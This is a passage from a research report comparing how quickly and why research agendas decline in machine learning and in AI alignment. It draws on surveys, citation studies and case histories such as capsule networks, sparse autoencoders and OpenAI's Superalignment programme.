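4. Researchers turn to the method's flaws, such as its cost or its biases, or try new designs. This is the "explore" phase, and it sometimes produces the next key paper.

BERT, a language model that anyone could download and adapt, shows how large the exploit phase can get. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the main NLP archive cited it. One interviewee said that adapting BERT to yet another task would probably give high accuracy, which was fine, but that the work would end there.

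The cycle adds a reason for decline that is hard to classify as refutation, replacement or any of the others. Researchers can lose interest in a method that still works, before anything better exists, because the easy papers have already been written. This resembles the decline of a solved problem, except that only the easy part has been solved. It may have happened to new loss functions for generative adversarial networks.

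Most interviewees considered exploit work low-status, but several had done it early in their careers as a hedge against riskier projects. Exploit work also attracts citations. When asked to identify their own, one researcher joked that they could sort their papers from most to least cited.

Nearly all the interviewees worked at Western institutions, and all had published at least three papers, so the study missed people who gave up early. ChatGPT came out just as the interviews began, which may have made past upheavals seem more alike than they were. Gururaja and colleagues checked the accounts against citations and word counts, which confirm the shifts but not their causes.

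### What alignment researchers say

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on how promising they found various research directions from the Shallow Review's 2023 list. The three, who work at AE Studio, recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong. Respondents rated evaluations and interpretability most promising, followed by practical ways of adjusting current models, then using AI to solve alignment, and finally theoretical work.

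Unlike the NLP researchers, they predicted their colleagues' ranking accurately, so it is unlikely that many people avoid alignment theory because they underestimate its support. They did misjudge other opinions, though. They expected their colleagues to see work on safety and AI capabilities as incompatible, but most did not.

Respondents generally doubted that alignment research was on track to succeed, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. So they thought some directions were clearly better than others, but not that the best ones were enough. AE Studio has a reason to highlight these doubts because it pursues what it calls neglected approaches, but it also released the anonymised data so that others could check the finding.

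About 60% of the sample had been involved in alignment for less than two years. The technical safety workforce has grown by 21% a year. At that rate, if nobody left, only about 32% of its members would have joined in the past two years (1 − 1/1.21²). The higher figure could mean that many people leave soon after joining, or only that newcomers are more likely to answer a post on LessWrong. If early departures are common, an agenda's popularity could change quickly even though hardly anyone changes their mind, because each new group of recruits chooses which agenda to work on.

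AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism, the charitable movement behind some of alignment's main funders. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports both sets of results. A commenter on the post objected that larger surveys of the movement had given different results, and AE Studio replied that it had sampled only people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. AE Studio recruited people for the alignment survey in a similar way, so those results may depend just as much on who saw the recruitment post.

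A newer survey reached people in a different way. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Respondents scored each area they knew from one to five on two questions:

- Importance: would solving its main problems significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage?
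- Tractability: would an extra $10 million over two years bring significant, measurable progress?

Six of the ten areas with the highest combined scores involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and practical work again ranked above theory. But respondents rated only 5.2 areas each on average, so the average area had fewer than three raters. The top area, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from three people. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited mainly researchers whose papers they had used to illustrate the areas, so many respondents were probably rating their own line of work. And the two-year limit by definition disadvantages slow theoretical research.

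People may give theory more credit when they answer in their own words. When respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, discussed how to prevent disaster, their main answers included building a fundamental science of AI, along with technical solutions, regulation and spreading a safety mindset.

None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they can't show how often alignment researchers change their minds. Asking the original respondents AE Studio's questions again would be an easy way to find out, and could include those who have since left the field.

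### Benchmarks that pick a winner

A benchmark is a shared test that ranks methods by score. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks changed how AI researchers decide what counts as progress. Most sciences rely on what Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation, in which reviewers and readers weigh several qualities of a claim and slowly reach agreement. Benchmarks are a type of formal evaluation, which gives a quick, clear result on one quality, usually accuracy.

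They base their history on interviews, archives and computational analysis. From 1955 to 1987, AI researchers had many theories of how to build thinking machines, generous government grants and little oversight. This led to unproductive rivalry between camps, then disappointment and funding cuts. The US government then pushed the field towards measurable tasks. From about 2012, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) outperformed other methods on those tasks because it gained most from larger datasets and faster chips.

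Koch and Peterson found that several established methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded rapidly after about 2014, according to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). They attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, because researchers could reliably raise its scores with more data and computing. When only a record score earns a prestigious publication, improving a proven method is safer than trying a new one.

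Andrew Gordon Wilson, quoted in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), credits the ImageNet benchmark with overcoming the stigma around deep learning, although some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees blamed the emphasis on benchmark scores for the lack of funding for neural networks before 2011. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers ignored statisticians' advice to lock test data away and still made rapid progress.

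This cause applies to only some alignment research. Researchers can measure whether a probe detects harmful requests, but they have no agreed score for comparing theories of agency. If an agenda concerns future models, even a result on today's models is open to dispute, because supporters can say that a failed test used the wrong kind of model, and critics can say the same about a successful one.

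If this explanation is right, alignment work with measurable results should converge on a few methods, as machine learning does. In theoretical work, rival approaches should coexist until funders lose patience, as they did in early AI. Abandoned theories would also be harder to revive, because there would be no benchmark like ImageNet on which they could suddenly beat their rivals.

### Hardware and software that favour some ideas

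Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips, whether or not it is better than its rivals. For example, graphics processors helped revive neural networks but handled capsule networks poorly.

Gururaja and colleagues found a similar "software lottery". One interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Researchers used to write most of their own code, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time reimplementing other people's papers. Shared libraries have since cut the time a new student needs to get started from six months to a few weeks, but they only help with the methods they support, so unusual methods have become harder by comparison.

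Experimental alignment work uses the same chips and libraries as the rest of machine learning, so this cause clearly applies to it. If the explanation is right, agendas should do well when a student can pursue them on a freely available model with existing tools, and badly when they need a new kind of network or access to a company's private models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, tried in its secret programme to replace the standard way of training networks, and would have had to build much of its own software.

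Hardware cannot explain the popularity of theoretical research as directly, because mathematicians don't need graphics processors. It may still matter indirectly. If a newcomer can get an interpretability result in a few weeks but needs a year to contribute to agent foundations, better interpretability tools will draw people away from agent foundations.

### Unclear sources of improvement

Lipton and Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that papers often fail to identify where an improvement comes from. Readers may then credit a new design for gains that came from tuning, as happened with architecture search. To find the source, a team would have to remove one change at a time and measure the effect.

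The problem has persisted. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites later studies in which the choice of test set often decided which method looked best, and in which changing the random starting point could change results by more than the reported gains. It argues that researchers should value ideas, and experiments designed to test them, more than small improvements in scores.

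Weak standards make a topic less stable because it can grow on gains that aren't real and then decline when someone runs a fair comparison. Alignment has the same weakness wherever its papers report gains, as researchers discovered when they found stronger baselines for sparse autoencoders. Alignment agendas that report gains should grow fast and then decline slowly after re-tests, much as architecture search did.

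Theoretical agendas usually report no improvement that anyone could re-test, so people have to find their mistakes through argument. David Matolcsi's critique of the Alignment Research Center showed that this can work, but he had worked inside the group, and few agendas have a critic with that experience.

### Large fields and established work

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that new directions can emerge more slowly as a field grows. Readers who cannot keep up with new papers rely on the well-known ones, and authors relate their work to those papers so that busy reviewers can place it. New ideas also compete with so many others that none gathers attention gradually. In citation data from 241 subjects, Chu and Evans found that when a field published more papers in a year, the most-cited papers took a larger share of citations and the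 list of leading papers changed less.

Another explanation is that fields settle down as they age. A young field may try many approaches, find a productive one and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that their analysis can't rule this out.

Machine learning seems to be a counterexample, since it is enormous and its leading methods still change within a few years. A blog post on the paper, also titled *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests deep learning was able to spread because small labs could easily check that it worked. If that is right, a field's size slows change mostly where claims are hard to verify.

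Alignment is moving towards that combination. In 2021, a reader could have kept up with its papers by reading about one a day. By 2025, keeping up took more than ten a day, and many of the papers make claims that are difficult to check. If the explanation is right, alignment changed direction easily when it was small and will do so less easily from now on. The explanation would be weakened if agendas listed in 2025 disappeared as fast as those listed in 2023.

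Alignment is still small compared with many scientific fields, and a newcomer's post on its forums can reach most of the field's influential people. But nearly all the safety papers in Silva's count appeared at ordinary AI conferences, where they compete with other papers for the attention of overloaded reviewers.

### Funders and employers

Older NLP researchers told Gururaja and colleagues about a time of "patient money", when the US defence research agency DARPA gave grants without asking for specific results. One said this ended after Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001 and began to demand yearly scores. Koch and Peterson say influence later shifted from government to large technology companies, which could pay for the data and computing that deep learning needed.

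A funder can therefore keep a field's direction stable for years and then change it quickly. Concentrated funding should make turnover uneven, though not necessarily high. Several agendas might end in the same year because one donor or company changed its priorities, even if the agendas had little else in common.

This cause is clearly present in alignment. OpenAI ended the Superalignment programme with one decision, and donors' loss of interest may have contributed to the decline of agent foundations. Machine-learning topics are usually better protected because groups in many countries, with separate budgets, work on them. But the difference is one of degree, since 74% of respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey thought that private firms had too much influence on NLP.

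Funding may also affect what people think their colleagues believe. In the effective altruism survey, respondents guessed that others would rate AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 for promise, but the actual average was 3.84. AE Studio noticed that the most heavily funded causes matched these guesses better than people's real opinions, and suggested that members were mistaking large funders' priorities for those of the whole movement. The alignment researchers did not misjudge their colleagues' views on research directions in this way. Funders may have less effect on opinion there, or researchers may have already come to share the funders' preferences.

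If an agenda ends soon after losing its funding, the timing alone doesn't show that the loss of funding ended it. The donor may have withdrawn because the research had stopped producing results. It would help to know whether the researchers looked for other money, and what they would have done if they had found it.

### Does alignment select for tractable problems?

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, has proposed an explanation specific to alignment. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks they work on problems where progress is easy and give little attention to those that will decide whether humanity survives.

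This can happen without anyone choosing an easy problem on purpose. Wentworth imagines one newcomer who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for governance work. Another spends the same months on debate, gets some small but tangible results and stays. Suppose 100 newcomers split equally between a hard problem and an easy one, and 20% of the first group and 80% of the second remain after a year. The field then has 10 people on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one, although the newcomers had no preference.

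Some of the survey evidence fits Wentworth's story. Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers favoured evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious. O'Brien and colleagues identified eight areas that respondents rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. One was eliciting latent knowledge, which the first newcomer in Wentworth's story fails to solve.

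Many researchers who study current models disagree that they are avoiding the main problem. They expect the first dangerous systems to closely resemble today's models, so they see learning to test and monitor today's models as direct work on the danger. The ratings give them some support, since nine respondents rated monitoring AI agents 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, on average. If the respondents had seen this work as merely convenient, they could have rated it high for tractability and lower for importance.

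But respondents rated areas they knew well, and people who have stayed in an area are likely to think it matters. If Wentworth is right, they are also the people who remain after the selection process he describes. The definition of importance is also a problem, because a monitoring tool could prevent $10 billion in damage without helping to control a system far more capable than its overseers. No survey can settle the underlying disagreement, which is about whether methods that work on current models will also work on such systems.

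In the inventories, which provide a rough check on the selection process, agendas for understanding existing models survived more often than theoretical ones. Wentworth's argument predicts a gap in that direction, but so do the explanations based on benchmarks and funding. Asking people why they left theoretical agendas would help to separate these explanations. Wentworth's account would gain support if most had run out of ideas, while funding would be the better explanation if most still had ideas but no salary.

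## Comparing speed and reasons on one yardstick

Survival over two years in one field means little beside survival over five years in another. The yearly exit rate puts both on the same scale, as the fraction of topics or agendas that exit in an average year:

h = 1 − S^(1/t)

Here S is the fraction still active after t years, and S^(1/t) is the yearly survival rate. If 70% of a set of agendas survives for two years, the yearly rate is the square root of 0.7, or 0.837, so about 84% survive each year and 16% exit. Halving the two-year loss of 30% would give 15%, which is a little too low because fewer agendas are left to exit in the second year.

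The formula gives one average for the whole set. A new agenda is probably more likely to end than one that has already lasted ten years, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agenda.

### How quickly alignment agendas exit

The table applies the formula to the 47 agendas traced from the 2023 inventory to the 2025 one. The last two rows give the results if the doubtful cases are classified the other way.

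| Which agendas count as survivors | Survivors out of 47 | Exit rate a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 12 | 49% | 37–61% |
| Loose rule | 31 | 19% | 12–28% |
| Loose rule without the four weak matches | 27 | 24% | 16–34% |
| Loose rule plus the three possible survivors | 34 | 15% | 9–24% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions in small samples. They account for chance but not for mistakes in matching. They also assume that each agenda's outcome was independent of the others, although some agendas shared a funder or a team, so the real uncertainty is larger. The best single estimate is the loose rule's 19% a year, because that rule is closest to the definition of an exit.

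*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* tentatively predicts that a couple of its agendas will still be around in 2028. At a loss rate of 49% a year, one or two of the 47 would last that long, so the forecast makes sense if agendas are tracked by name. At 19% a year, about 17 would last, with an interval of 9 to 25.

### The missing figure for machine learning

A fair comparison would take the machine-learning topics that were active in one year and count how many had disappeared a few years later. The test for disappearance has to be strict, because a single active researcher was enough to put an alignment agenda on the 2023 list. A topic could reasonably count as having disappeared when the five big conferences publish nothing on it, under any label, for two years in a row. *Measuring scientific buzz* (2018) used a similar waiting period. It followed keywords that first appeared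 between 2003 and 2014, then used 2015 and 2016 to check whether any that had disappeared came back.

Nobody seems to have published an exit rate of this kind for machine learning. Khanbayov and Kurban come closest. Their data include 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, but they report only how many of these tripled. They describe their yearly counts as openly available, so someone should be able to calculate the exit rate from them.

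Their published results are consistent with an exit rate anywhere from zero, if every topic survived, to 49% a year, if only the 30 topics that tripled did. The upper figure is 1 − (30/223)^(1/3).

For topics of this size, the true exit rate is probably near the bottom of that range. Khanbayov and Kurban name several topics that shrank or stalled, but none that disappeared. Even the four waves have not exited, since researchers published on capsule networks, generative adversarial networks, architecture search and adversarial examples in 2024 or later. A single-digit exit rate therefore seems plausible, though that is a guess.

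Counting labels instead of subjects would give a much higher rate. Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking of the top 20 topics lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately. They also found four overlapping labels for AI agents, and they expect authors to settle on a smaller vocabulary. Some of those labels would then disappear even as the research kept growing.

The same thing happens in studies of science more broadly. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) describes work by Boyack and Klavans, who grouped papers that were often cited together, rebuilt the clusters every year and linked the ones that overlapped. About 44% of the clusters did not continue into the next period. The paper argues that such methods make science look more unstable than it is, because most grants keep an investigator on one topic for several years and topics should last at least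 that long.

Alignment's 49% annual exit rate under the same-name rule has much the same weakness, because the reviewers changed their headings between the two lists. If the exit rate is a constant h, the average lifetime is 1/h years, which is about two years at 49% and more than five at 19%.

We have no measured turnover rate for machine learning, so we can only compare alignment with possible rates. If machine learning's rate is below about 12% a year, alignment turns over faster, and if it is above about 28%, alignment turns over more slowly. Between those rates, 47 agendas are too few to tell which field is faster. So if the single-digit guess for machine learning is right, alignment turns over faster.

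### Why size could reverse the answer on speed

That difference may arise only because a typical topic is much larger than a typical agenda. In 2025, Arb Research listed about 800 links across about 70 agendas, an average of 11 each, including some background reading. A subject needed ten papers at five selective conferences in a single year to be among the 223 topics. Many alignment agendas would have failed to qualify even if every blog post had been a conference paper.

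The difference disappears when the units are larger. None of the 13 broad problems in the 2023 inventory has exited, and none of the four machine-learning waves has either.

Comparing smaller units could reverse the result and show alignment changing direction more slowly than machine learning. The survey of generative adversarial networks discussed earlier reviewed 33 variants, many of them closer in size to an alignment agenda than the whole topic is. If researchers had stopped developing half of these variants within two years, the exit rate would be 1 − 0.5^(1/2), or 29% a year, compared with 19% for alignment. Nobody appears to have done this count, but it would be fairly easy.

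A small agenda can also lack a heading by chance. If an agenda produces two works a year on average, at random times, it has a 14% chance (e^(−2)) of producing none in a given year. If all 47 agendas were that small and nobody had stopped work, about six would have produced nothing in 2025, but 16 had no heading. Arb Research reduced this risk by contacting people from most of the agendas that seemed to have no output, so chance probably explains fewer than six of the 16.

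### Growth, small teams and hidden work

Three other objections are less of a threat to the estimate.

Alignment and machine learning grow at different rates, which badly distorts comparisons of paper shares, as the example of a topic with constant output showed. Growth does not dilute exit rates, because they are based on counts of agendas rather than shares. But growth can still help agendas survive, because a growing field has more newcomers who might take over when someone leaves. Alignment's staff grows by about 20% a year, and if that growth stopped, more agendas would probably end.

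Alignment is also a much smaller field than machine learning. About 600 technical staff work on about 70 agendas, which is fewer than nine people each on average, and losing two of them could end an agenda. However, in the 2023 inventory, agendas with the equivalent of two or fewer full-time researchers survived almost as often as the rest. If small teams do make alignment less stable, that would explain a faster exit rate, but the rate would still be accurate. Someone deciding whether an abandoned agenda is worth revisiting would want to know why agendas end as well as how often.

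Hidden work is harder to rule out. The inventories include forum posts but leave out private documents, chat servers and unpublished company research, so an agenda that continues only in private looks like an exit. Hidden work would change the answer if it brought alignment's exit rate down to 5% a year. For that, about 42 of the 47 agendas would have to be alive, so about 11 of the 16 missing ones would have to be continuing in private. A few may be, but 11 seems too many. Company research in machine learning is also often private, so correcting for hidden work in both fields would probably change the gap less than correcting for it in alignment alone.

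### Why the nine cases declined

The reasons for decline are easier to compare than the speed, because the case histories give reasons for both fields. The table lists the reason that seems most important in each case and any others that contributed.

| Case | Field | Main reason | Other reasons | Did a published test undermine a central claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Machine learning | Superseded | Partly refuted | Yes, mostly after growth had stopped |
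| Generative adversarial networks | Machine learning | Superseded | Partly absorbed | Yes, that new loss functions brought steady gains |
| Architecture search | Machine learning | Refuted | Superseded | Yes, that clever search produced the gains |
| Robustness to small image changes | Both | Absorbed into work on language models | Many defences refuted | Yes, for many individual defences |
| Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind | Alignment | Superseded | Partly refuted | Yes, that they recover a model's true concepts |
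| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's private programme | Alignment | Orphaned | None known | No |
| Eliciting latent knowledge at the Alignment Research Center | Alignment | Absorbed | None known | No |
| Shard theory | Alignment | Absorbed | None known | No |
| Superalignment at OpenAI | Alignment | Orphaned | Partly absorbed | No |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, Superalignment could be labeled absorbed instead of orphaned. But two differences are large enough that they would remain if one or two labels changed.

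Published tests undermined a central claim in all four machine-learning waves but in only one of the five alignment cases. Five cases picked at random from the nine would include all four waves about 4% of the time. Leaving out robustness, which belongs to both fields, raises that to 7%. These percentages mean less because the nine cases are not a random sample.

The other difference is that two alignment programmes ended because an organisation's leaders stopped them, while no machine-learning wave depended on one organisation.

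The inventories give a little evidence on whether agendas end for lack of money. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* gives rough budgets for some agendas, and nine of the 47 had less than about $500,000. By the loose rule, four of those nine (44%) survived, compared with 27 of the other 38 (71%). The five that did not survive included a one-person project on self-fulfilling predictions with $33,200 and a two-person project on defining loss of power with $60,300. Projects like these could easily have ended when a grant ran out. But all five were theoretical, and theoretical agendas survived less often in general, so nine cases are too few to tell whether the five ended for lack of money or lack of progress.

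### Cases that people remember because they fell

Choosing four waves known for their decline affects the comparison of reasons. Researchers had re-tested all four thoroughly, which is why their histories are so detailed, but few declining topics get that much attention. The choice does not bias alignment's exit rate, which comes from a list that reviewers made before anyone knew which agendas would last.

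Open disagreement seems to be rare in machine learning as a whole. Muntakim and colleagues used software to classify 573,126 links between papers on language, vision and machine learning. Only 1.5% were disputes, in which one paper challenged another's claim or result. About 33% were repairs, in which one paper addressed a limitation that the other had acknowledged, making repairs about 23 times as common as disputes. Three annotators confirmed about 80% of a sample of the labels. The software looked for explicit wording, such as a statement that the authors challenge an assumption, so it would miss a paper that disputed earlier work only by reporting a lower score. Even so, refutation is probably much less common in ordinary topics than in the four waves.

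Topics that faded less dramatically fit the same pattern. Support vector machines lost ground to deep learning, and the label "pre-trained language models" became part of a broader one. Schaefermeier and colleagues found that work on clustering, classification and pattern mining declined because researchers had already explored these general topics deeply and often replaced them with more specific problems. In this report's terms, these topics were superseded or absorbed. None of the accounts mentions a failed re-test or a team that left and was not replaced.

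A larger and less selective sample would therefore probably have fewer refuted machine-learning topics, and the contrast in failed tests would shrink. The contrast in orphaned work would remain for topics of this size, though perhaps not for very small projects. A method that one doctoral student invents may well end when the student graduates, and nobody writes its history. Superalignment had an estimated 30 staff, so one person leaving does not explain its end.

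Selection affects the alignment cases too, but it makes their result more convincing. People who drift away usually write nothing, so the documented departures should overrepresent failed tests, yet they include only one. The cases in the table also cover only two of the 16 agendas that disappeared between the inventories, Superalignment and shard theory. If researchers mostly left the other 14 without publishing an explanation, few of those agendas can have ended in a published refutation, unless an outsider ran the test.

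The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's unpublished results may have shown that its idea was wrong. If so, the idea appears "orphaned" only because outsiders can't see those results.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examined machine-learning scientists during the rise of deep learning and found that those who persisted with their topics had less impact. One analysis matched 926 pairs of scientists who had similar records before 2013, including how much they published and how close their work was to deep learning, but who later differed in persistence. All of them were still publishing after 2013, so even this larger sample omits anyone who had left by then, and those people may matter most. The analysis also measured impact within conferences that increasingly favoured deep learning, and could not fully separate the conferences' preferences from the quality of the research.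 Some machine-learning topics that seem to have been superseded may therefore have declined partly because tastes changed.

### Two fields that share people and methods

The remaining objection is that machine learning is not an independent baseline for alignment, because the two share researchers, conferences and models. This overlap matters little for the exit rate, because alignment papers are a small fraction of machine learning papers and removing them would hardly change machine learning's rate.

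The rise of language models also disrupted both fields. Both inventories date from after the release of ChatGPT, so 19% a year may be higher than in a quieter period. A comparable figure for machine learning would have to cover the same years.

Sharing people and methods should make the fields more alike, so it is unlikely to cause the difference in reasons. It may help explain the exception, sparse autoencoders. This alignment case is the closest to ordinary machine learning, because researchers could test sparse autoencoders against a simple baseline on labelled data. If it were counted as machine learning, all five machine-learning cases would include a failed test, and none of the four remaining alignment cases would. The difference may therefore be between work that an outsider can test on existing models and work that nobody can test yet, and alignment research includes both.
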